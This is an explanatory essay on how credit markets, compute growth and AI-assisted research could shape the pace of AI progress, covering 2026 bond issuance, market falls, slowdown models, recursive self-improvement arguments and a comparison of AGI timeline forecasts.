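Brill (2026), a bond manager at Invesco, writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may set the pace of AI development. The five cloud companies sold about $277 billion of bonds in 2026 up to 11 November, compared with $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. These figures come from the rating agency Fitch, as reported in a German-language article, *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The 2026 bonds equal about 36 per cent of the capex Fitch expected for the year. If capex were $1.1 trillion in 2027 and the companies borrowed the same share, they would need almost $400 billion.

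Broader counts of AI-related debt in 2026 range from more than $500 billion to more than $680 billion. The lower figure comes from Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, and the higher is a Federal Reserve measure cited in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The counts overlap, so adding them together would count some debt twice.

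Lenders now distinguish sharply between borrowers. In the three months to early December, the extra interest investors demand over safe bonds rose by a median of 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It rose by 1.18 points for data-centre projects, 1.78 for Oracle and 5.57 for the neocloud CoreWeave, whose unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5 per cent.

Under the earlier formula for required revenue, each dollar of equipment must bring in 44 cents a year if investors want a 10 per cent return, 46 cents if they want 11 per cent, and 57 cents if they want 17.5 per cent. A rise of one point would hardly alter Meta's plans, but few projects could earn enough to cover CoreWeave's rate. CoreWeave said it would avoid unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027. It expected to pay only 7 to 7.5 per cent on a loan secured on Nvidia chips, so even a weak borrower can borrow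 if the lender can seize the equipment.

Some of the lending comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies and expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030 (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026). They also found that these companies paid about the same interest as other private-credit borrowers (6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, against 6.1), although share prices implied exceptional profits. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. That doesn't quite follow, because a lender gets the same repayment whether the borrower does fairly well or brilliantly.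 A company can therefore be an average credit risk and still have a small chance of enormous profits, which only its shareholders would collect.

Other debt doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre costing about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Meta will rent the site under five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It may leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta must make up the difference. The venture pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, but the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's accounts. The large cloud companies have about $970 billion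 of lease commitments, including $660 billion off their balance sheets.

Deals like this delay the effect of a credit squeeze on compute. Hyperion's money was in place four years before its opening date, so a squeeze in 2027 would mostly hit sites due to open near the end of the decade.

The AI laboratories are more exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026, and Van Nieuwerburgh says they in effect rent the creditworthiness of the cloud companies that supply their compute. In October the investment firm Blackstone reportedly told investors that Anthropic might at first be rated below investment grade, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. Anthropic's commitment to spend more than $800 billion on compute is less alarming than a debt due soon because it runs to 2045, but lenders still have to believe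 that the revenue will come.

### The market falls of October and November 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology, reached a record on 6 October. On 22 October it fell 2.6 per cent after a batch of company results, according to The Business Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end sharply lower* (2026). Meta fell 7 per cent that day after posting its first cash outflow in more than a decade, even though its profits beat forecasts. A week later Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever, and on 30 October the Nasdaq fell another 2.86 per cent and an index of chipmakers fell 7.2 per cent. On 2 November the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index of large companies, was more than 10 per cent below its peak but still up 11 per cent for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026).

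November was worse. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 10 per cent in the week to 20 November, its biggest weekly loss since March 2020, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *ما أسباب الهبوط الكبير في أسهم "وول ستريت"؟* (2026). That erased its gains for the year and left it about 18 per cent below the October record. Nvidia fell 23 per cent in the week despite strong results, partly because Reuters had reported an official investigation into its accounting. Anthropic's shares, which sold at $83 in the offering, began trading on 19 November and closed at $88.91 the next day.

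Customers kept buying. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent at Amazon, 48 per cent at Microsoft and 103 per cent at Google. The falls in share prices are therefore weak evidence about AI's abilities, and may matter more because they make it more expensive to raise money. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and a company whose share price drops by 20 per cent has to issue 25 per cent more shares to raise the same sum.

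Few of the big builders were close to running out of money. Meta held more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a quarterly shortfall of $2.1 billion for almost ten years (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But Phillips also argues that the boom now depends on capital markets, and Meta's shortfall will widen if it builds faster. Amazon's Andy Jassy kept to his spending plan for 2026 and forecast 40 per cent growth for the cloud business in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), but he said this in October, before the larger fall.

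A wider downturn could also reduce AI spending by cutting revenue from the companies' older businesses. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. Advertisers cut budgets in a recession, and advertising pays for much of what Meta and Alphabet build.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Forecasting the effect of a slowdown requires a rule that connects compute with capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived one from two trends. METR's time horizons and the compute OpenAI used for research and training had both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019.

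They assumed that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, written here as training compute C times an algorithm factor A. They also assumed that developers find better algorithms by running experiments:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β,

where E is the compute used for experiments and k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, while a high A slows it down, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

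If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic quality (A) settles where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast. If A grew faster than this, A^β would grow faster than E^λ, and A's growth would slow. Algorithms therefore improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. For OpenAI, λ/β is about 0.95.

Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, each 1 per cent of extra effective compute must have lengthened the horizon by the same percentage throughout. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 0.454 per cent. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then

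growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute,

or about 0.89 times the growth of compute, with both measured as logarithmic rates. When compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend. When compute only doubles every year, its logarithmic growth rate is half as large, and the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had trained each model. The test is only suggestive, because it covers two families and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. The gains from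 compute also seemed to shrink for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own compute projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and holds growth at the 2029–30 rate after that. OpenAI expected its compute to grow at about the old pace until around 2028 and then more slowly. On this path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

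The higher success rate suffers a longer delay because models reach it later, when more of the remaining work falls in the slow period. In a simplified version,

delay = (T − S) × (1/f − 1),

where T is the number of years the milestone would take at the old pace, S is the number of years before the slowdown, and f is the fraction of the old growth rate that remains. If growth drops to a third after three years, a milestone four years away slips by two years, and one six years away slips by six.

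The delays would be even longer if compute has diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 per cent rose from two years to seven.

The model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research without more hardware, because it treats experiments rather than researchers as the limit on new algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still reduce the growth of horizons by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. But that calculation assumes that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems able to do the same work could multiply much faster.

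### Progress since the projection

The projected slowdown begins around 2028, so nobody can test the projection yet. How much the slowdown would matter depends partly on progress before then. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon in December 2025. At seven months per doubling, models would reach that horizon around the end of 2028, close to the paper's no-slowdown date of 2029. At four months per doubling, Kokotajlo's estimate in early 2026, they would reach it around August 2027, before the slowdown could delay it.

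A four-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with the rule, which would require compute to grow about elevenfold a year instead of fourfold. The big cloud companies' capex only doubled in 2026, although one laboratory's compute can grow much faster than the industry's. Algorithms may have improved faster than the rule allows, perhaps with help from AI, or laboratories may have moved compute from experiments to training. The measured horizons may also overstate the newest models' abilities, which would fit Naam's finding that agents at OpenAI improved much more slowly on the staff's own work.

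### AGI by about 2030, or much later

The limits on compute also support the claim that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later. Training compute can keep growing fourfold to sixfold a year only as long as AI takes a small share of the world's resources. If the five big American builders doubled their capital spending every year from about $800 billion in 2026, they would spend about $12.8 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world economy.

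Physical limits could constrain growth sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a new site can wait several years for grid capacity and permits, and that the most advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, notably TSMC in Taiwan. If these limits did constrain growth, developers would try a huge range of new training scales before 2030 and far fewer each year after that.

A forecaster might think the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 factors of ten. If effective compute grows by one factor of ten a year, developers cover half that range in six years, so her median date for AGI is six years away. If growth instead drops to a quarter of that rate after the fourth year, developers cover four factors of ten in the first four years and take eight more years to cover the next two, so her median moves to twelve years away.

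| Chance that AGI has arrived within | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 12 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 33% | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Growth falls to a quarter after year 4 | 33% | 38% | 42% | 50% | 67% |

The yearly chance of general intelligence arriving falls from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent. "Much later" is a little too strong, since she still gives a 17 per cent chance that it arrives in the eight years after the slowdown begins.

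Her range matters as much as the slowdown does. If she thought AGI needed at most six more factors of ten, her median would be three years away with or without the slowdown. If she allowed for 24 factors, the slowdown would move it from 12 years to 36. If she kept the 12 factors but saw a 25 per cent chance that no amount of compute is enough with current methods, the slowdown would move it from 8 years to 20. Trouble in credit markets should therefore have little effect on the forecasts of people who already expect AGI very soon, but a slowdown greatly changes the forecasts of people who are less sure.

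### What could soften a slowdown

The example may underestimate progress in algorithms. It has effective compute growing by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, which is only 1.8-fold. If better algorithms doubled effective compute every year, as in the illustration at the start, it would grow faster than that even with no new chips, and the median would be less than 11 years away. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently contributed about 3.5-fold a year, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about twofold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, the median would be under eight years away.

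In the model, better algorithms also depend on growing compute, which is a reason to doubt that they could make up for having fewer chips. If experimental compute stopped growing and β were 1 (an illustrative value), algorithms that had been improving 3.5-fold a year would multiply effective compute by about six over the next four years, instead of 150. How much algorithms can compensate depends on whether researchers mainly lack good ideas or the compute to test them.

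A crash would also leave cheap chips behind. Lenders who take over a failed data centre would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that cloud companies might respond to weak demand by moving work from rented sites to their own, so the rented ones could empty first. If rents halved, a laboratory with an unchanged budget could use twice as much compute. In the example, that doubling equals less than four months of growth at the old rate, or about 14 months at the slower one. But the gain would happen only once, and the chips would age while manufacturers made fewer new ones.

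A laboratory could get a larger boost by moving existing compute from experiments to training. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of a laboratory's research compute and experiments use the rest. Raising training's share to half would increase training compute fivefold, equal to nearly three years of growth at the slower rate, but it would cut the compute for experiments by more than two-fifths.

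Companies with large profits could also keep spending without borrowing. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, the five big builders generate about $720 billion of cash a year, nearly as much as their capex, although some of it comes from laboratories that are spending investors' money. Even if AI spending held steady, the cumulative total would grow more slowly each year. By the estimate used earlier, these companies spent almost $900 billion on AI from 2024 to 2026, including $600 billion in 2026. Another $600 billion a year would increase the cumulative total by 67 per cent in 2027, 40 per cent in 2028 and 29 per cent in 2029, before allowing for better chips or the retirement of old ones.

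Governments might step in too, since many regard AI as strategically important. They could fund one developer instead of replacing the whole industry's spending, because only one has to succeed for AGI to arrive. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt site would cost about $205 billion, or roughly $50 billion a year over four years, which a rich country could afford. A site ten times as large would cost about $2 trillion at the same prices. A government could therefore pay for one more large increase in compute, but probably not for a tenfold increase every few years.

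## Would superhuman AI follow, and would it need commercial success first?

AI is still worse than skilled humans at many cognitive tasks. People who expect superhuman AI soon after AGI think AI will match skilled humans at nearly all of these tasks and then overtake the best of them. Most think the second step will take months or a few years, because AI will by then be doing the research that improves AI. But it could be slower, and AI might take thirty years to get from a competent professional's level to well beyond the best experts.

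### Good and Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

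Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't explain how AI would get there from human level. His word "unquestionably" is also too strong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could nearly stop.

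The philosopher David Chalmers set out the whole sequence in *The Singularity* (2010), with three premises:

1. People will build human-level AI within centuries.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow within decades. Chalmers meant a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

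He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI with an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain might not qualify, because the builders might not know how to improve the copy. Training neural networks seems to qualify, since more compute and better algorithms have so far produced better models.

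He relied on a "proportionality thesis" for the third premise, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, an AI 10 per cent better than humans designs one 5 per cent better than itself, which designs one 2.5 per cent better again. The series never gets more than about 21 per cent above human level.

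Chalmers allowed for this kind of diminishing return, for a ceiling on intelligence, and for disasters such as war. He took most seriously the possibility that people would choose not to build such systems or would stop others from doing so. Local opposition to the data centres that AI depends on already led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

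### How AI speeds up AI research

Chalmers's argument gives no reason to expect superhuman AI within a few years of AGI. Forecasters who do expect this think AI will speed up AI research. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, writes code to test it, runs the test on many chips, and uses the result to decide what to try next. AI is taking over the coding first. Researchers then spend more of their time waiting for chips and choosing experiments, so the next large gain would come from AI that chooses experiments well. If its choices made each experiment twice as informative, a laboratory would learn as much from half the compute.

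AI models show early signs of this ability, which researchers call taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Building a model also involves finding training data, scaling up small prototypes and testing for safety. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others.

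Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the strongest version of the idea, that AI able to do all of this work would quickly develop better AI, which would develop better AI still. Sceptics often reply that the laboratory would have no more chips than before.

### When progress accelerates

The rule that Whitfill and colleagues used for better algorithms leaves out AI's own help with research. To add it, suppose that raising algorithmic efficiency, A, speeds up research in proportion to A^φ, because better algorithms make AI a better researcher. If compute and human staff stay fixed,

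growth rate of A = k × A^φ / A^β = k × A^(φ − β).

As before, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If φ is larger than β, AI's help grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. If φ is smaller, progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general form of this condition. The table shows what the condition implies if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

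| φ − β | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| +0.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the bottom row, the equation produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so φ must fall at some point. Scarce compute is one likely reason. An AI that designs ten times as many experiments is little help if the laboratory can't run any more than before. Some algorithms also improve results only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could get no benefit from discovering them.

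AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one stage almost to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

The time needed to build each new model sets another limit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides AI's help with research by the growing difficulty of that research and calls the result, roughly φ/β here, a reproduction number. When this number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of models to the next, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person. But the effect can't grow by more than that ratio in each development cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle,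 it grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research goes.

Several laboratories together can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times the original at the same laboratory and, through published research or staff who change jobs, 0.4 times the original at its rival. The total is 1.1, so improvements grow across the two laboratories, although they would die out within either one alone.

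### Is the loop strong enough?

In a rough estimate from public data, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so maintaining that pace has required research effort to double each time efficiency doubled. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For AI alone to supply the extra effort, each additional ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive.

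Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at around 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which comes to 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop did not yet sustain itself over that period.

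The conclusion is fragile. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the average return of 9 per cent. That average also doesn't show whether the return has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the return over those points was 19 per cent. But if AI has made research only 1.5 times as productive, the average return is less than 3 per cent. In a METR (2026) note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill, two of its authors, wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

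Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give a similar shortfall if AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is well within the range of current estimates. Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would have taken a human less than 15 minutes, its models finished only 86 per cent without help. Fully autonomous research would require them to complete a series of tasks that take weeks or months.

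In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and Naam notes that the chart showed no work that AI had completed autonomously. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of speed, because AI may be leading work that was never slowing research down. Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling of its pace that month. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more.

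METR published a stronger result in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers from August to October, and they published what they could. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language account, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the acceleration was 1.9-fold (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

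METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold effect of AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's work.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details would help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

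METR's finding is still good evidence that AI can speed up research a lot without doing all of it alone. In a May 2026 review, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that possibility. Naam's point about 15-minute tasks is therefore evidence against fully automated research arriving soon, but much weaker evidence against a large acceleration with people still involved.

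But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Burtsev points out that fast progress can occur below the threshold, and that a system above it may at first look ordinary. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving it, the laboratory would reach the harder ideas sooner and slow down there. Better evidence would be a series of models that each added more to the speed of research than the last, with compute and staff held constant, but nobody has published that.

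### Use before sale

If the loop became strong enough, revenue would probably be a late sign of it, because a company can use a model for its own research before selling it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on AI rose from about $150 a day in July 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

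Companies hold some models back for longer. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The company had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Until then, OpenAI's sales could show only what customers would pay for older models. Another example is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which was higher than the 1.7-fold figure in the company's Haiku 5.5 system card partly because METR had data on unreleased models.

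A six-week delay between first using a model and first selling it hardly matters at the current pace. But in the bottom row of the table, the ninth and tenth doublings together take less than six weeks, so a company could make its algorithms four times as efficient during that delay. An observer who relied on revenue would then see the acceleration only after most of it had happened.

### Who pays for the experiments

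Superhuman AI could therefore come before the revenue from selling it, but the laboratory would still need money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the cycle of revenue and compute as a second loop, alongside the research loop. In their equations, the strengths of the two loops add up, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. They estimate the research loop at about 0.6, because each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research productivity and the loop would need 15 per cent to reach 1 alone, so the revenue loop would have to supply more than about 0.4.

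At that strength, a self-sustaining acceleration would need commercial success, or at least investors who expected it. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, so confidence could sustain spending for some time even if sales lagged. If the strength of the research loop alone rose above 1, the laboratory could keep accelerating without revenue growth by paying for the compute it already had, until a shortage of compute weakened the loop again.

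The money loop could also become much stronger as AI nears human level. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, which could bring in $20 or $200 an hour. With margins that high, companies would build as many chips as they could. Competition might push the price of that work down towards $2 an hour, as the earlier arguments about cheap imitation suggest, and the laboratory would then have much less to reinvest. New chip factories also take years to build, so this loop is slower than one that works through software.

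Customers may also matter as a source of training data. Cunningham and colleagues include data in the money loop because wider use of AI produces more of it. If AI can learn office work or management only by doing a lot of it, developers need customers who will let it try. In that case, a laboratory that kept its models to itself might develop AI that was excellent at AI research but not superhuman at nearly everything.

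### Human level as a milestone

There is little reason to expect AI to stop at human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and did not evolve for mathematics or programming. AI in a data centre has none of these limits. It can also work faster than a person, and developers can copy a skilled system thousands of times. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving, even though human play was no longer a useful target.

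Language models might be different because they learn first from human writing, and a system that only imitates people could level off near the best of them. But developers also train models by rewarding correct results, which need not resemble anything a human has done. This works best where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported a claimed proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The claimed proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

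The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. AI's abilities are so uneven that it will not reach human level at any single moment. AGI, as defined here, arrives only when AI's weakest important abilities catch up with skilled humans, and by then its strongest may have been superhuman for years. How soon superhuman AI followed would depend on how quickly the weakest abilities kept improving. The wait could be short if a general breakthrough in learning had let them catch up, or long if each needed its own data and practice.

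AI could become superhuman at research first and reach AGI as a result, partly reversing the usual order. The research loop needs AI that is good at AI research, which might still be poor at office work. Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that AGI is harder than this kind of self-improvement because it needs new ideas, not just faster coding. He may be right about today's tools, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn on the job, the ability Patel thought AI most lacked.

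## What dates do forecasters give, and how have they held up?

In November 2026, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project concluded that AI would probably become superhuman at AI research in 2027. Their milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is an AI that a company would rather use without human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), their strict standard for AGI, would arrive before 2028.

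Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised if something close to that didn't exist by the end of 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his date for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. Full recursive self-improvement means that AI builds better AI without human help.

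Larger groups give later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported medians of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023.

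Some well-known researchers have also been sceptical of early dates. Sarma and colleagues cite Yann LeCun as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away, in an interview that FutureSearch (2025) used to support its own later dates. He gave that estimate two months before the new coding agents greatly impressed him.

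| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | under 50% in 2027 | none stated |
| Clark | Oct 2026 | full recursive self-improvement possible | 2027 | none stated |
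| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030, possibly 2027 | none stated |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | Oct 2032 | the site's own criteria |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | June 2026 | better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | June 2026 | same | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
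| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | no major disruption to science |
| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI | about a decade away | none stated |
| LeCun | Oct 2024 | human-level AI | several years to a decade, or much longer | none stated |

### Why the dates are hard to compare

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they are predicting different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before AI met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. Metaculus has to use criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its target easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, which leads to earlier dates.

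The 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is also conditional. It is when the median expert gave AGI an even chance, assuming that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. They would give AGI an even chance only at a later date, when the conditional forecast reached 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

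Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have predicted what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and this condition makes their dates earlier. For example, a forecaster might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 under that condition, but also see a 30 per cent chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to delay it until 2028 or later. The overall chance for 2027 is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, so the forecaster would consider arrival that year unlikely overall, despite considering it likely under the condition.

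Deliberate slowdowns are now a practical concern. OpenAI shelved a release planned for October, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026) that it had also stopped training its newest systems. Amodei called on all leading labs to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

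Pausing training delays progress more directly than postponing a release does. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the public debate had not stopped its work by then.

### How the AI Futures dates moved

The group's best-known date comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median. For example, a forecaster might give 5 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent to 2029. Her most likely year is 2027, but her probabilities don't add up to 50 per cent until the end of 2029.

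The table tracks the median forecasts of two of the scenario's authors. The 2025 milestone, a superhuman coder, was slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is more demanding than either.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
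| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Their dates followed a wider pattern. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people shortened their forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, lengthened them later in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026.

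Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one forecaster now expects AGI later than he did before. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it hadn't happened. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time by the start of 2028, and that fully automating AI research would require more than that. Most routes to full automation before 2028 therefore seemed to need a breakthrough. He accepted that steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete might make automation by 2033 more likely, but didn't think this outweighed the evidence for a later date.

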